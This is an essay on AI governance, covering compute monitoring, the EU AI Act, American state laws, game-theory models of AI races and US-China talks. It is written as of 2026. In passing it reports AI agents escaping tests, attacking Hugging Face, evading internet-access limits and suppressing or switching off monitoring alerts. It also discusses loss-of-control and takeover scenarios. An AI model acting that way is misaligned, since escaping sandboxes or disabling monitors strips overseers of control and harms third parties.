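| 3 | 5,900 chips, 8 megawatts | 740 chips, 1 megawatt |

A satellite analyst would be very unlikely to identify a one-megawatt data centre. Governments could respond by lowering the compute threshold for monitoring each year, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and universities.

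Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many sites. If they divided the 160,000 chips among 100 sites, each would have 1,600 chips and draw about 2 megawatts. This would make satellite images far less useful, but the developers would still need all 160,000 chips, so regulators could still use a registry to notice that they were missing. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals on the pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will work almost as well as training at one, so they want monitoring equipment in small data centres as well as large ones.

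Abilities that a model gains after training are harder to control. A reasoning model does better when it has more time to work on a problem, and a user can also run many copies of a model and choose the best answer. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this extra computing. Running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, and the copies don't need to be linked by the fast connections that training requires. But running thousands of copies for months would still take a large stock of chips, which inspectors could look for. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to uses on this scale.

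The most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as chips made for AI, so states would have to include them in the agreement or get manufacturers to limit their capabilities. Even then, a criminal gang with a downloaded model and a few dozen chips would be too small for the system to detect.

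## Speed of change and what regulators can know

Even a regulator who could count every chip would not know what the models trained on those chips can do. Developers learn this mostly by testing a finished model, and they sometimes miss capabilities.

Collingridge (1980) described the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The social control of technology*. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, businesses and daily habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse or correct when they turned out to be wrong, rather than count on better forecasting to solve the problem.

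A related difficulty is the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology outpacing "the speed of governance and regulation". This leaves some activities under outdated rules and others under none. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would avoid the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it wouldn't know what to prohibit.

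### Cars and the internet

Regulators faced both problems with earlier technologies. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress didn't pass the first broad federal law on car safety until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. By then Americans had built suburbs around the car. The law still worked. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, and deaths per mile have since fallen by about three quarters. Similarly, the public began using the web in the early 1990s, but the EU's main privacy regulation took effect only in 2018, after some of the world's largest companies had come to depend on targeted advertising.

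Legislators have moved faster on AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the EU had binding rules for general-purpose models in force by August 2025. American states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But AI also changes more while legislators work. The European Commission's first draft of its AI law, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them later.

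Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comparing AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made driving safer without stopping it. The comparison is partly fair, but those measures came after decades of deaths. Seat belts also keep working because collisions and human bodies change little from year to year, whereas an AI safeguard has to work against new abilities that the next model may have.

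### What a regulator can find out

A car maker chooses a car's top speed when designing it. An AI developer can predict fairly well how much extra training will reduce a model's average error, but not which skills the model will gain. The developer has to test for these skills after training, and can miss one that none of its tests cover. Users sometimes discover more skills when they connect the model to other software.

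The tests also saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers released GLUE, a set of language tasks, in 2018, and models passed the human score about a year later. They did the same on its harder successor by early 2021, and some newer tests have lasted only months. A law that defined a dangerous model by its score on a named test could be out of date before it took effect.

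Most people who understand a frontier model well work for the company that built it. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that people closely involved in a technology's development may know more than everyone else, even at the start, when Collingridge's dilemma suggests that nobody knows much. Governments have tried to build their own expertise. Britain and the United States have testing institutes, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a scientific panel including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supports the EU's regulators. Outside experts still depend on developers for access to unreleased models and for records of what those models did.

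In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state has no independent count to check this against. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

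European officials had the same trouble. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in November that companies were filing incident reports but that the Commission had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

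Car regulators have also relied on misleading measurements. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to limit their emissions during official tests, which American authorities exposed in 2015 after university researchers measured the exhaust on the road. But Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had done, so the threat of punishment could have deterred them. That threat helps less when the company has also been misled. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

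### The European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with this ignorance partly by measuring training compute, which a developer can calculate before it knows what a model can do. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The 160,000 chips in the earlier example of a training run would exceed this threshold in less than two days.

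A fixed compute threshold is simple to apply but becomes outdated, because the training compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's estimates put the original GPT-4 above the threshold and the more capable DeepSeek-V3 below it. The drafters expected this and let the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, or change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

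The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with sales of $40 billion a year could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

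The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and whether any had affected European companies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had not yet penalised anyone. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

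Any such case will test whether the Act applies at all. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and the agents escaped from models still being tested. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The companies could challenge that reading in court. If they won, European regulators would have little power over a dangerous model during the months when only its developer can observe it.

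The EU has postponed another large part of the Act, its duties for high-risk uses such as software that ranks job applicants. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. One reason was that the standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow.

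The EU acted much faster on sexual images. Early in 2026, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok created nude pictures of real people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* attributes a ban on tools that make such pictures to the resulting outrage. The ban has applied since 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The harm was easy to see, and legislators could describe it without measuring a model's abilities. They don't have these advantages with a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

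### The American states

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing risks and then follow it. Like several American proposals, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

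In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that promised to rate each new model in four areas, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, then accused the company of breaking the law at least three times by releasing models without these ratings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no ratings in the documents for any major model released since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control.

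California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His two main claims are that the company misled the public in breach of the state's unfair-competition law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers a whole community. Legislators wrote neither law with AI in mind. General laws like these cover new technologies without amendment, so counting only AI statutes makes the pacing problem look worse than it is. But general laws usually apply only after something has gone wrong, and a judge has to decide what safe testing would have required.

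OpenAI replied that every major developer faces the same challenge and that it had strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be only $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models or to give up profits would matter far more than a penalty of that size.

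New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced its main duties yet. It will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has concentrated on uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in hiring or promotion in a way that discriminates, and must tell workers when they use it. This rule doesn't become obsolete when models improve, but courts have yet to settle how a rejected applicant can prove discrimination by a program she never saw.

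The federal government may still override some of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that an executive order is not a statute, and that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on the challenges to the original.

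### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal means of enforcing it.

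On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the companies pay the auditors, the first real test will be whether the auditors publish findings that embarrass a company.

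A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, has long brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy policies. It is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A signatory that advertised its audits and then ignored them might face a similar case, although the FTC would have to choose to bring it.

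### Few companies to supervise

Frontier AI is easier to supervise than traffic in one respect, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic directly. For apps that make nude images, which many small developers can build, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps spreading. Regulators keep this advantage only as long as frontier training stays expensive, and it doesn't extend to people who download open-weight models.

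Rules about process also age more slowly than technical limits. A law can require a company to test for loss of control, publicly explain how it tests and report failures, without naming a specific test. The dispute over SB 53 shows some of the benefit of such rules. The Midas Project had no access to Astra, but it could notice that the promised ratings were missing by comparing public documents.

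The dispute also shows the weakness of such rules. The project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that finds its own framework inconvenient can write a looser one. Outside auditors could make that harder, provided they know enough to question the company's tests and can see more than the company chooses to show them.

Even incident-reporting rules depend on lawmakers foreseeing the kind of incident that occurs. As passed in 2025, SB 53 made a loss of control reportable if it killed or injured someone, and separately covered models that deceive their developers to get around controls. An agent that escaped and broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone did not clearly fit either category.

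Legislators will therefore have to correct these rules often, as Collingridge advised. The EU can adjust its compute threshold quickly, but some members of Congress have proposed blocking new state AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The technology industry wants a single national standard because conflicting state rules are costly to follow. A bill that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting would set a national minimum and let states go further (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Companies would still face different rules in different states, but a state that discovered a new danger could act without waiting for Congress.

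## Racing between states

A government that slows its own AI companies can't slow a rival's, so it has to guess what the rival will do. Political scientists call the resulting problem the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, others feel less safe and respond, and all of them can end up worse off than if none had acted.

Two countries can enter an arms race even if neither wants a war. Suppose one builds an AI system to find and repair flaws in its own computer networks. Its neighbour fears an attack and builds a similar system, which alarms the first country. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea of this "security dilemma" in a 1978 article, thought it was worst when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI makes the two hard to tell apart because a system that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws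 to exploit.

The security dilemma explains why two cautious governments might both speed up. Researchers try to work out when this will happen using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race in which two countries each make one choice, at the same time. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or go faster by moving resources away from reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country gets AGI first.

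The first country to reach AGI receives A. The other receives B, because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country hurries, both lose c, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

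Against a cautious rival, hurrying raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Hurrying is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The table shows one country's expected payoff when A = 10 and x = 0.3.

| Choices | B = 2, c = 1 | B = 2, c = 3 | B = 8, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| It hurries alone | 6.6 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| It is cautious alone | 3.4 | 1.4 | 7.6 |
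| Both hurry | 5 | 3 | 8 |

With B = 2 and c = 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by hurrying, whether or not the other hurries. But when both hurry, each gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get if neither did.

If c rises to 3, hurrying alone yields only 4.6, so a country that expects its rival to be cautious has no reason to hurry. But a country that expects its rival to hurry will still hurry too, because that yields 3 and caution yields only 1.4. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual hurrying are both stable, and the result depends on what each side expects of the other.

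If hurrying is as dangerous as it was at the start (c = 1) but second place is worth 8, the dilemma disappears, because hurrying adds only 0.4 to a country's expected winnings while the danger subtracts 1. The claim that the first to a breakthrough dominates means that A is far larger than B. In this model, belief in that claim is what keeps either country from leaving a dangerous race on its own.

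Oddly, caution is never the best response in the model to a rival that hurries, however large c is, because the cautious country suffers c anyway and also gives up some of its chance of coming first. This follows from the assumption that a second hurrying country adds no further danger. Two reckless programmes are probably more dangerous than one, and Abraham and colleagues accept that changing this assumption could change the countries' choices.

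### If the race lasts many years

Governments can change course during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries play in rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any round with probability p. Until it arrives, each country earns returns from ordinary AI, which are C if both are cautious and F if it hurries alone. If each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, mutual caution is stable when

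((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1, the term in square brackets equals 0.6. If each round is a year, caution needs to yield only 0.07 more per year than hurrying alone when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, but 5.4 more when the chance is 90 per cent.

A cautious country may not earn more than one that hurries, since the one that hurries could win customers in the meantime. But both countries can still remain cautious if they can punish each other. In one version, both stay cautious until one hurries, and then both hurry permanently. Suppose mutual caution earns each country 2 a year, mutual hurrying earns 1, and hurrying alone earns 3. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, keeping the agreement is worth 24 in total and breaking it about 16. At 90 per cent, keeping it is worth 6.2 and breaking it 6.8, so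 the agreement fails. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when governments think AGI is close, even if their views about dominance haven't changed.

Punishment also requires someone to notice the cheating, which depends on the verification methods discussed earlier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of AI races, assumes that outsiders see new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay gives a cheater more time before anyone retaliates.

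RAND's simplified model assumes that hurrying affects who gets AGI but not when it arrives, that both countries have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the risks, and that their governments decide how fast companies work. It also combines the rewards of inventing AGI with those of putting it to use. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower might even do better than the leader by learning from its work. The evidence on diffusion supports a fairly high value for B with today's AI, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Anyone arguing for racing has to assume that this won't hold for AGI.

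### Knowing how close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an earlier model. It allows any number of teams, which could be companies or states, and each chooses how careful to be, not just whether to hurry.

Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

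Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en. They derive other formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies these formulas with µ = 1.5, so that the range of skill matters somewhat more than the range of safety.

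| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity between teams makes a race much safer, while having more teams usually makes it more dangerous. Surprisingly, information about rivals' progress also adds to the danger. A leader that can see a rival just behind has to drop nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. It can be careful if it knows it has a comfortable margin, but that doesn't make up for the added danger in close races.

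This need not conflict with Abraham and colleagues, who want the United States and China to share information so that each can see the other being cautious. The two studies are about different information. Knowing a rival's pace can reassure a government, but knowing how close the rival is to winning can frighten it. An inspector who counts chips learns something about both, which is another reason to prefer inspections that report only whether a state is keeping the rules.

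### When pausing is in a state's own interest

In the Oxford model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything.

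A state that pauses against a pausing rival gives up some chance of winning but avoids the risk of causing a catastrophe itself. For two equally capable states, Roussel and colleagues' formula makes a mutual pause stable if

C ≥ 2.59W − 1,

when luck plays a fairly small part in who wins. With W = 1, the catastrophe has to be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If W is below about 0.39, a mutual pause is stable even if the states put no extra cost on catastrophe. This agrees with RAND's result that the race loses its force when second place is valuable.

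The next table applies their formulas with W = 1. It compares a race between equal states with one in which the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Outcome | Equal states | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both pausing and both racing are stable | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
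| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

If a catastrophe is bad enough, a state will pause even if its rival doesn't. This can't happen in RAND's model, where a country that holds back still suffers the full harm from a rival's haste. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger instead depends on the winner's precautions, so a cautious state prevents the catastrophe if it still wins. A clear lead makes it easier for the frontrunner to pause, but the laggard may use that pause to catch up.

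The result depends on the model's generous assumptions that pausing removes all the risk and that a paused state can still win. The choice it describes is therefore between careful and careless development. A real moratorium would stop both states from building superintelligence while it lasted, and nobody knows how to make superintelligence completely safe afterwards. Roussel and colleagues also think doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. But one state always wins in their formulas, so what they call technological uncertainty measures how much luck matters.

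They argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, citing open letters from researchers, polls, the safety institutes founded since 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than the paper suggests. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

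Other models reach different results mostly because they make different assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Unsurprisingly, both states race, since the formula has no term for a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which an unsafe player risks losing only its own winnings. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety is stable once that risk reaches about 52 per cent. But racing also remains stable up to about 92 per cent, so both players may keep racing even when the technology is extremely dangerous.

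### Are states really racing?

All these models assume that governments want to reach AGI first and can decide how fast their companies go. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of an AI race and said "we must stay ahead", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). But American companies decide how to train their AI models and pay for most of the work.

The evidence about China is more mixed. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. But Wu was describing one company's plan, and the Chinese government may have other priorities. Abraham and colleagues cite reports that China may be focusing on using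 AI widely, while the United States focuses on frontier models.

China's chip policy also suggests that it is not sprinting towards AGI. In 2026 it held back imports of advanced Nvidia chips, which a government would hardly do if it expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world within a few years. It might do so if it expected a long contest in which making its own chips mattered more. China and the United States are clearly rivals in AI, but there is much less evidence that both governments are sprinting towards AGI.

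Beliefs about the race can still shape policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that tested this. In six runs, participants advised an imaginary American president. They first read intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

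Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it bypassed the government's usual procedures, and more seriously considered options that could speed up American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a claimed breakthrough was real and whether the advantage would last.

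We can't learn from the exercise whether China is racing, because RAND wrote a Chinese sprint into the scenario. But it shows how much depends on an assumption officials would have to make quickly.

Some people therefore think talk of a race helps create one, which is why Tomasik hesitated to discuss the subject in public. RAND's model shows how this could happen. Suppose second place is worth 8, as in the last column of the first table, but one government believes it is worth 2. That government will hurry. The other knows the true value, but once its rival hurries, it gets 8 by hurrying too and only 7.6 by staying cautious. Both end up with 8 when they could have had 9. Even if neither government believes the first to a breakthrough will dominate, each may hurry because it thinks the other believes it.

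In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had helped to show that the United States was ahead, but it went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would encourage secrecy, which makes this kind of mistake harder to correct. It also warns that officials might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

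Talk of a race can't fully explain the hurry to develop AI, since companies would compete for customers even if no politician mentioned China. And if the first to a breakthrough would dominate, there would be an incentive to hurry even if nobody talked about it. But a false belief that the first would dominate could cause much of the same harm as a true one.

### Companies that slowed down

AI companies face a similar choice. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its safety policy's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that a pause is easier for a clear frontrunner. It also means the policy constrains Anthropic least in a close race, when companies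 have the most reason to cut corners.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy but isn't slowed down much. Slowing down is harder to do alone, which is why Amodei wanted the rest of the industry, and eventually other countries, to take part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

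AI companies stopped some work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in tests.

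So a leading company can stop for weeks without a treaty, even with competitors close behind. But these pauses mostly followed accidents or worrying tests, and the companies chose what to stop and when to resume. They also had private reasons to be careful. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company, OpenAI, not its competitors, faced the investigations and the lawsuit. In RAND's model, the harm from haste falls equally on everyone. If more of it fell on whoever hurried, caution would more often be the better choice for a developer, which is a good argument for holding developers legally responsible for accidents. But legal responsibility would do little to prevent a catastrophe that destroyed the company along with everyone else.

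### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The main achievement came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. The formal dialogue then lapsed for two years, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

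Expectations for the September summit between the U.S. and China in Washington were low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The summit still produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

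On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Afterwards Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, but gives no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them.

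Bessent reported one specific agreement between the presidents, that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a more general report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

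Neither president gave up the race. Trump repeated his line that whoever wins AI wins, and Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to Frudd. The two countries may have been able to agree on it because warning a rival about an accident, or keeping an officer in charge of a major attack, doesn't require either of them to develop AI more slowly. Such steps could prevent a war from starting by mistake.

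They could also encourage racing, because in RAND's model, anything that makes hurrying less dangerous also makes it more tempting. If the penalty for haste falls from 3 to 1, two countries that were both cautious have a reason to start racing, and each ends up with a payoff of 5 instead of 6.

Exchanging test methods is a smaller promise than joint guardrails, but it could do more for restraint. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation requires both countries to share an assessment of the risks and to know that they share it. If American and Chinese testers found the same dangerous behaviour in their own models, each government would have better evidence that the other had reason to be careful. After Shenzhen, Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

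## What it would mean for the first winner to dominate

Whether winning would be worth a dangerous race depends on what kind of advantage the winner would gain and how long it would last.

### Four kinds of advantage

The first winner's lead may be only temporary. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it looked far ahead of Google, but a year and a half later Google was competing seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses this example in *The free world must prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), to warn Americans against assuming that China can't catch up.

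A first-mover advantage is any benefit of having been first, and it can outlast the lead. Suppose a company sells the first good AI system for hospitals, and thousands of them build their records and routines around it. A rival that matches the product two years later may still struggle to win those customers.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, uses the term for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. For example, AI might raise a country's income, which would pay for data centres that let it use more AI. If the country's economy started out the same size as a rival's but grew by 30 per cent a year while the rival's grew by 5 per cent, it would be about 8 times as large after ten years and 70 times after twenty. The rival might still have nuclear weapons that protected it from invasion.

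A decisive strategic advantage would overcome even that protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Sytsma quotes, as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state would have one if its AI could disable every rival's nuclear weapons and stop anyone else from building advanced AI. This requires more than the ability to destroy a rival, since the United States and Russia could each devastate the other but neither can control what the other does.

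Bostrom's definition concerns what someone could do, whether or not they would. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, prefers to count only advantages the holder might plausibly use. A terrorist group might use a germ weapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared an immune few, but a democracy couldn't. A government judging a rival can more easily assess ability and willingness separately, since a new leader can change willingness overnight.

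If someone used a decisive strategic advantage, they might create what Bostrom calls a singleton (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005), a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and it might leave most people to run their own lives. States could also create one by agreement, without anyone winning a race.

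Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. A good one could prevent arms races and other problems that separate states can't solve. But when a single state goes bad, its people can flee, and other states can overtake it or intervene. A bad singleton would have no such escape or outside check, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

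### The five premises

The claim that the first to a breakthrough will dominate everyone else depends on five premises:

1. AI progress at some point jumps or starts to feed on itself.
2. The leader's margin outlasts rivals' efforts to copy it.
3. The leader can convert the margin into military or economic power.
4. Rivals cannot stop the conversion by theft, sabotage or threats.
5. The leader keeps control of its AI and chooses to use the advantage.

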